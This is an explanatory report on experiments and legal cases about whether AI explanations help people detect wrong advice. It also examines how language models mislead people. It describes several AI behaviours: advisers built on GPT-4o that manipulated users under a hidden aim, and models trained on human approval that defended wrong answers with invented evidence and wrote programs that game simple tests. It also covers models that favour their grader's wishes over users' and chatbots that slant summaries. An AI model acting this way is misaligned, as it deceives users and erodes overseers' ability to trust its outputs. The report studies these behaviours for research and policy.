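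Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong AI advice. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an image explaining which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

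Some of the biased models relied on features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The images clearly showed this, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that her team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

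| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0 percent. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss of accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would have made up for only part of the loss. Clinicians also have less at stake in a survey than at a bedside, and may read explanations less carefully.

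*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a smaller experiment that also found no clear benefit from explanations when advice was mostly good. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

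Written explanations did better in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with help from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

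Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses do not clearly support that conclusion. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4 percent of the time. Without it, the rate was 25.0 or 30.6 percent, depending on whether the short text with the diagnosis was correct. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists accept more right diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75 percent when it did not. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. It was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases that GPT-4 got right in all formats or wrong in all formats, although this also removed the cases in which the format made the most difference.

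The third format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief justification for each. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3 to 80.0 percent of the time, far more often than those who saw the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that doctors stop looking for other possibilities because a list of five seems complete. The groups rated the model about equally helpful, so again their ratings did not reflect their results.

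Other studies are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment that varied whether the advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations scored higher on a measure that combined accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The combined score doesn't show how much each part contributed, and the review also lists this experiment among those that found signs of overreliance or similar biases.

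An alternative to explaining doubtful advice is to withhold it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. On decisions where the model was likely to mislead them, clinicians were right 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent of the time when they saw its predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered when the software hid those predictions and showed a message leaving the decision to them. But they then failed to give needed treatments more often than without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no real system could identify its own mistakes as reliably.

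### When an explanation adds something

Across these experiments, explanations seem to help when they contain information that the reader lacks and can check. ChatGPT-5's comments pointed out logical relationships that students had missed and could compare with the text of the question. GPT-4o's narratives mostly restated a table, and the readers of beer reviews could already judge the tone.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides a way to test the first half of this rule. It begins with an ideal reader who has all the model's inputs and knows how every pattern in them relates to the right answer. This reader learns nothing new from an explanation computed from the inputs and the model's output. For example, a loan officer who could draw every possible conclusion from the full file would gain nothing from SHAP values. Explanations can therefore improve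 decisions only because real people miss some of the information in the inputs.

To estimate how much an explanation could add, Guo and colleagues compare two scores:

possible gain = R(A, Z) − R(A)

Here A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and Z stands for the explanation. R(A) is the best score anyone could achieve from those decisions alone, and R(A, Z) is the best score from the decisions and the explanation together. If the difference is close to zero, the explanation adds almost no useful information to what people's decisions already reflect. Researchers can calculate the difference after testing people without explanations, before they run a full experiment.

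Guo and colleagues applied the method to the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues and to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. For the beer and book reviews, the possible gain was about zero for almost every kind of explanation, and the actual effect on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. People judging hotel reviews had much more to gain, and explanations helped them:

| Explanation of the hotel-review prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
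|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of influential words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

The contrast between the tasks supports the idea that explanations need to supply something people lack. But the random highlights fit poorly with the second half of the rule, because they gave readers nothing to check. Guo and colleagues attribute to Fok and Weld the claim that explanations help only if they let people verify a recommendation, and they reject it. An explanation may help indirectly if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

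Random highlights have no such connection with the system's mistakes, so their effect probably has a simpler cause. The system was right 87 percent of the time, and people alone did little better than chance. If the highlights only made people follow the system about 9.5 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would rise by 7 points. Guo and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not error recovery, so their reanalysis cannot rule this out. It shows that people can benefit from explanations they cannot check, but not that such explanations help them catch mistakes.

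The first experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows another weakness in the rule. The images showed clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had used, which they could not have known otherwise, and they could see that it was irrelevant. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, calls an explanation "revealing" if both it and the advice are wrong, and "misleading" if only the advice is wrong. The biased models' explanations should have been revealing, yet clinicians' accuracy fell almost as far with them as without them.

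Participants may not have looked at the explanations closely enough to catch wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention, and 87 percent missed it. This was the easiest case in the set, and all of these participants had already given the answer that the system then recommended. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them. Written explanations took people the longest, but the extra time did not always help. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched to the system's answer 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. Among participants with experience, the rates were 51.1 and 36.9 percent.

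Some evidence suggests that explanations can prompt people to reconsider. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, participants who would have been wrong on their own moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation of a wrong AI prediction. This seems consistent with Guo and colleagues' account, since these participants had much to learn from an explanation. A loan officer who already agrees with a wrong recommendation may never read the explanation closely enough to reconsider.

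## Experiments in which advice or explanations mislead people

Even an honest explanation can leave a loan officer relying on wrong advice. Someone who wants to mislead him can also invent evidence for a wrong recommendation, present the recommendation as an expert would, or instruct the AI adviser to steer him towards a particular loan. Researchers have tested all three methods on volunteers. Measuring how much harm the explanation does requires comparing people who see wrong advice with an explanation to people who see the same advice without one. Only the experiment with invented evidence made that comparison.

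### Invented evidence about news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to judge 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false". The other also saw a sentence or two of reasons, which the language model GPT-3 had written to support whichever verdict the system gave.

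| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone on belief | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, but the system called it true | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |
| True, but the system called it false | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |

The explanations made wrong verdicts more harmful, and both increases were statistically significant. But the explanations account for only about 30 percent of the total effect. Most of it came from showing participants the verdict without any reasons.

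Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, in that people changed their ratings more after reading them. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who gives a false headline a 2 can lower the rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can raise it by three after a deceptive one. If participants could initially tell true headlines from false ones at all, their ratings could, on average, change more toward the wrong answer than toward the right one.

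Many of the deceptive explanations consisted of further false claims. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), lists among its materials a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland. GPT-3 called the headline false and claimed that he had never visited troops there, only in Germany. A reader who did not already know the facts would have had to look them up to detect the error.

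Other explanations would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. GPT-3 called a headline about Biden's falling approval ratings false because a conservative group had paid for the poll, but that does not prove the ratings hadn't fallen. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline had this kind of logical gap, people believed the headline 0.35 points less. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. A loan officer can look for such gaps without knowing whether the facts are right, but this check fails when someone has invented facts that do support the conclusion.

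Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after such an explanation. Because participants rated their own knowledge, this result may reflect overconfidence.

The earlier version also describes about 600 other people who judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. For them, a deceptive explanation had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong verdict. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing when little is at stake. The explanations may also have had less room to add to the effect, since wrong verdicts alone changed beliefs about trivia much more than they changed beliefs about news.

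About half the feedback was wrong in both parts of the experiment, a much higher error rate than a bank would tolerate. The researchers also selected GPT-3's better explanations and measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. Newer models can write more convincing explanations than GPT-3, so the size of the effect may differ today.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) consider an attacker who cannot change a system's answer but can rewrite its explanation, for example by intercepting the text on its way to the user. They gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an answer and an explanation of a few sentences, written by the language model Llama 3.3. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and gave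 the main reason for their rating.

The main measure is what Fan and colleagues call the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers with benign explanations

The name can be misleading, because a gap far from zero can be a good result. People who can tell right answers from wrong ones produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

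In about 65 percent of ratings, participants cited the explanation as the main reason for their trust or distrust. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on explanations cannot detect the errors behind them. But participants chose their reasons after seeing the answers. Those who recognised a mistake would probably have cited their own knowledge, leaving those who missed it in the group that cited the explanation. Among ratings based on prior knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, participants trusted right answers more by about 0.37 points, so they had some ability to distinguish them from wrong ones.

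The experiment also shows less about persuasive wording than its definition of the gap suggests. The definition contrasts a persuasive explanation with one that uses no special framing, but in the experiment the explanations for right and wrong answers were written to the same templates. The gap therefore measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with similar explanations. Nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much trust the explanation added.

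The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more. The subject mattered too:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
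| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

A participant can check a step in a logical argument on the spot but has to look up a medical claim backed by a statistic. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations help most when they contain something the reader can check, although the result in business was disappointing.

Fan and colleagues also compared styles of explanation. People tended to trust wrong answers most when the explanation cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals were mostly less effective than neutral wording. The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable because each received few ratings. The seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats make 126 combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right answers each, so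 some combinations will reach the top of the ranking by chance.

An attacker could also adapt an explanation to its reader. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to a person's criteria can steer decisions, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. For example, an attacker who knows that a loan officer cares about job stability could emphasize it in a misleading explanation.

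Participants without a degree and those aged 18 to 24 were the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Participants without a degree trusted wrong answers only 0.19 points less than right ones, compared with 0.56 points for those with a bachelor's degree. The difference was 0.14 points in the youngest group and 1.07 among people aged 65 and over, though few participants were that old. Fan and colleagues recruited partly through a university, so many of the youngest participants may not yet have finished a degree. They compared age and education separately, so they cannot tell which mattered.

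They also describe people with high initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable. This group did trust wrong answers more than others did, giving them an average rating of 4.61. But it gave right answers an average of 5.78, and measured by the gap between the two ratings, it was among the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether such people are in more danger depends on how much trust they need before they act on an answer, and the experiment didn't record their decisions, only their ratings.

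### Advisers with a hidden aim

An adviser can also mislead people over a whole conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all built on the language model GPT-4o. The neutral adviser was told to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

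Half the participants dealt with purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and half with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

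| Change of choice | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful changes in purchases, 62.3 percent with the hidden aim and 35.8 percent with the neutral adviser, but the conclusion is the same. The table uses the detailed results, where the shares of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent. Some of the harmful changes were from one bad option to another, so not everyone who made one had started with a good choice.

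The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, so giving GPT-4o the aim alone was evidently enough. Sabour and colleagues classified the messages from the adviser with the list and found invented information in only 3.9 percent of those about purchases and 1.9 percent of those about emotional problems. Far more often, the adviser associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings, drew attention away from drawbacks or presented them as benefits. Checking its factual claims would have caught few of these tactics.

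Only 23 of the 154 people who had talked to an adviser with a hidden aim (15 percent) mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, in their written comments. The share was highest, at 28.9 percent, for purchases with the adviser that had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, it was below 10 percent with either adviser. Nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected anything, so others may have had doubts and not mentioned them. Depending on the group, 76 to 87 percent of people called these advisers helpful.

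All the choices were hypothetical, so participants spent no money and did not have to live with the result. They played an imaginary user whose needs and budget the researchers had written, and the products had no brand names. People might be more careful with their own savings, or easier to influence when a real quarrel with a friend has upset them. The advisers also knew each participant's scores on a personality test, which a real assistant would have to infer.

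Because the researchers assigned advisers at random, the difference in outcomes is good evidence that the hidden aim caused harm, but it doesn't show how. The aim affected everything the adviser wrote, including which options it brought up, what it left out and how warmly it responded, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its explanations from that of the rest of the conversation. The experiment also had no group without an adviser. Some people moved to harmful options even after talking to the neutral adviser, and they might have done so just by thinking again.

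An investment experiment supports the same conclusion. In a press release about it, the University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that biased AI recommendations can draw people away from the best option even if they would have chosen it on their own. The researchers add that telling customers that AI is used is not enough, because what matters is the aim built into the system and who profits from it. A sponsor could supply such an aim by paying for recommendations.

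### Influence that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, somebody decided to mislead the participants. A language model can also sway people without being instructed to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The chatbot had made the reviews sound more positive. A loan assistant that summarises an applicant's file could slant it in the same way, and the loan officer would notice only if he read the file.

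Challenging the assistant may not help either. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants who questioned analyses that language models had written. The models argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding claims to credibility, more logic and appeals to emotion. This is reasonable when the model is right, but a problem if it defends wrong analyses just as vigorously.

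One source of such behaviour may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human approval. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. The developers want correct answers, but the reward model is trained to predict approval, so if people approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, training will encourage it.

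*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model. One small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote computer programs. People judged 250 answers that each model gave before this training and 250 that it gave afterward. The 35 judges of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it.

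The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. Approval of its answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with a reward model based on judgements of similar answers, and by 9.4 points with one based on general chatbot preferences. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. In all three cases, accuracy barely improved.

People became worse at spotting the model's mistakes after it was trained. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent under the first kind of training, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent under the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later mistakes were not on harder questions than the earlier ones.

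The trained reading model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. After training, the programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. It had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the checks that students wrote for themselves, and it learned to pass such checks without solving the whole problem.

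Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's activations. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that nobody intended.

These percentages are no guide to current assistants, because the models were far weaker than today's and three minutes is very little time to check an answer about a long passage. But the mechanism does not depend on a weak model. It requires only that the people or programs grading the answers cannot recognise some of the mistakes, and more capable models give them harder answers to grade.

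### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model might learn many separate habits that happen to please its grader, or it might learn to work out what the grader wants and provide it. The second would be more worrying because it could carry over to new tasks. Testing for it is difficult because graders and users usually want the same things. For example, if researchers teach a model that its grader prefers short answers and its answers become shorter, the model may be seeking a high score, or it may assume that users also like short answers.

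*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this by making the model's beliefs about its grader and its users conflict. The researchers use invented documents to train the model to believe, for example, that its grader prefers short answers while its users prefer long ones. They then test which preference it follows. Because the beliefs come from training, the test question does not have to mention a grader.

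In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This suggests that the training had strengthened a general tendency to please the grader, beyond any particular habit.

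The run did not include safety training, so the finding may not hold for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. A model that sides with its grader also does not necessarily mislead users, because an accurate grader rewards correct answers. The danger arises when the grader has the same weaknesses as the human judges in Wen and colleagues' study.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

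Sabour and colleagues' advisers seem to have manipulated people. Wen and colleagues' reading model misled its judges more often after training, although nobody wanted it to. Whether it manipulated them is less clear and depends on what manipulation requires.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. On this definition, manipulation is wrong even when it does not harm the victim, because it takes away part of their control over a decision without their knowledge. The definition fits the advisers with a hidden aim, even though most participants found them helpful.

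The definition is ambiguous when applied to a trained model. If "hidden" means that someone conceals the influence, the reading model did not manipulate anyone unless the model itself can conceal things, because the developers could not have concealed an effect they did not know about. If "hidden" means only that the person is unaware of the influence, no intention is needed, but the definition then covers much harmless influence. For example, the order of the fields on a loan application may affect what an officer notices first, but few people would call the form manipulative. Susser and colleagues also require that the influence exploit a weakness. This excludes some harmless cases but perhaps not this one, since the order of a list affects people partly because their attention is limited.

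Another objection to the definition is that manipulation can be obvious. Of the 38 people who discussed purchases with the adviser that had a list of tactics, 11 mentioned signs of influence. It would be odd to say that the adviser manipulated the other 27 but not these 11, when it had treated them all the same way. A defender could reply that the adviser tried to manipulate the 11 and failed. This works if noticing the influence was enough to resist it, but people often give in to a guilt trip that they recognise.

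*(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk, 2022) proposes an account of manipulation that does not require the influence to be hidden. On this account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and do not care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. They may give good reasons, but only because good reasons happen to work. The adviser can therefore manipulate people who recognise what it is doing. The account also explains why it is wrong to choose one of many accurate explanations because it will keep an applicant from complaining.

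Training on approval looks careless in this sense, because it rewards an accepted answer equally whether the judge accepted it for a good reason or a bad one. But manipulation on Klenk's account still requires an aim, and critics can object that a language model has none. One response is that the aim belongs to the developers, who wanted people to approve of the answers and chose a method that rewarded approval regardless of the reason for it. They could then be responsible for manipulation without having intended to deceive anyone.

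Another response is to count a model as having an aim if its behaviour depends systematically on what it has learned will achieve some result. Højmark and colleagues' test provides evidence of this kind without requiring the model to be conscious. However, the test finds an aim to please the grader, and further evidence would be needed to show that the model seeks the user's agreement in order to do so.

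Carelessness may also be too broad a criterion for manipulation. The bank's software might show the officer a score of 0.8 and a recommendation to refuse, with no explanation, because its designers want him to follow the recommendation and never considered whether he would see the reasons for it. Calling this manipulation seems wrong, especially if the score is accurate. Klenk could answer that an accurate score is itself a reason to refuse, but then the designers would also have to care whether it is accurate. The criterion also makes manipulation hard to detect, because two systems could display identical text and only one be manipulative, depending on how its designers chose the text. The officer could not tell them apart by reading, and an auditor would need records of how the developers trained and tested each system.

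Which of these accounts is right affects who deserves blame and whether a rule against manipulation would cover a badly trained assistant. A bank can find out whether an assistant misleads its staff without settling that question. Following Wen and colleagues, it can give officers wrong recommendations on the same applications from the versions of the assistant before and after an update, and count how many they accept from each.

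## Court and enforcement records of deployed systems

The volunteers in these experiments judged headlines, exam answers and imaginary purchases. Court judgments and prosecutors' settlements concern advice that doctors and companies used in decisions about real people. These records can also establish facts that nobody could learn from the advice itself, such as who paid for it.

### Paid alerts in doctors' software

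Practice Fusion made medical records software that also showed doctors alerts about a patient's care, a form of decision support. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, mainly into payments it had taken from drug companies in return for alerts.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion advertised the alert as a good investment for that reason. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

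Practice Fusion admitted to this arrangement and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which spares it a trial as long as it keeps to the terms. It paid more than $26 million in fines and forfeited proceeds. Another $118.6 million settled civil claims, some of them about 13 further arrangements with drug companies. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and sometimes write its text. No court ruled on the claims about the 13 other arrangements, so those claims remain allegations.

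None of this required machine learning. The department describes alerts that appeared when a case met set criteria, which suggests that they followed written rules rather than a learned model. A faithful explanation would therefore have been easy to provide. The software could have shown a doctor, for example, that the alert appeared because the patient had reported pain at two visits in a row. The doctor would have known exactly what triggered the alert, but not that a marketing department had helped design it.

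With a learned model, a sponsor could buy the same influence less visibly, perhaps by paying for a sentence in a language model's instructions or for examples in its training data. Investigators who obtained the instructions could read the sentence, just as they could read an alert's criteria. But a preference learned from examples would not be written down, so investigators would have to retrain the model without the examples and compare the recommendations, or rely on invoices and emails.

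The settlement covered how alerts are created, not what doctors see on the screen. An independent organisation had to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, links to a collection of more than 400.

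The department is less specific about the effect on patients. It states that between 2014 and 2019 health care providers wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. Some of those providers would have prescribed the same drugs anyway. Estimating how many requires comparing them with providers who treated similar patients without the alerts. Sabour and colleagues' randomised experiment is better evidence of how much a hidden aim changes decisions, although the choices in it were hypothetical.

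### Why the number of cases says little

Nobody can work out from such cases how common manipulation is, because the records don't show what share of incidents reaches a court or a prosecutor. If ten cases are on record and one incident in 100 gets that far, there were 1,000 incidents. If one in 100,000 does, there were a million.

Court and enforcement records probably capture only a small share of the cases in which AI systems manipulate people. A person has to notice the influence before complaining about it, and few participants in Sabour and colleagues' study mentioned any sign of it. Even people who know an automated decision has gone against them seldom sue. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in negotiation between the person and the decision maker.

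The cases on record are also unlikely to be typical. Prosecutors could build a case against Practice Fusion because a sponsor had paid it. When training on human approval makes a model misleading, as in Wen and colleagues' study, there is no sponsor or payment to trace, and perhaps no offence. Such cases could be far more common than paid influence and still almost never appear in court.

### A refused phone contract

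A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found her not creditworthy. The customer, whom the courts call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

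The agency's explanation to CK was brief and apparently wrong. It sent her a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the score showed that she had very good credit. It could hardly have been the reason for refusing her a €10 contract. CK could tell something was wrong because the score contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with an equally inaccurate account of the weights, she would have had nothing to compare it with.

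In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert listed four things:

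- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert added that the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that she could check this information.

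The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how much the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, so they have to be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it reached the result. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. But a formula alone or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

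The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The judges said that the agency had to explain how the real assessment had come about, so even a clear account of some other calculation would not satisfy the law. This requirement goes further than some earlier rulings. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam had required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, averaged over all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court had taken a similar view.

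The ruling helps CK less in finding out whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check this. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that she may check the personal data the agency holds about her, but it did not add a right to verify the explanation. Its suggestion about different data also describes a counterfactual explanation, and the agency can choose which of many true counterfactuals to give her.

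The judges ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. An official may therefore see a formula that CK never sees, and could compare it with the explanation CK received, although the judges mention only weighing the interests.

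The Court says in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. So more than five years after winning her case, CK had to return to Vienna to learn what the agency would have to tell her, and few people would go to that trouble over a €10 phone contract.

### Who must explain what to whom

The GDPR duty in CK's case covers, at a minimum, decisions that rest solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU court had already held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. A bank could still argue that the duty does not apply because its loan officer makes the decisions and the software only advises him. That argument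 would be weak if the officer approves whatever the score suggests, and stronger if he regularly departs from it.

For loans, newer legislation largely closes this gap. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person makes the decision. They may also express their view and ask for a review. EU countries must apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

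The EU's AI Act adds further duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data | The person the decision concerns | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
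| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer of a high-risk system | The organisation that uses it | What users need to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk system | The person the decision harms | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 may add little for loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead. If the directive required less than Article 86 on some point, an applicant could argue from the words "to the extent" that Article 86 still covers the difference.

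In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 13. It published the amending regulation on 24 July, and the regulation took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the act as partly applicable, with full effect to follow in 2028.

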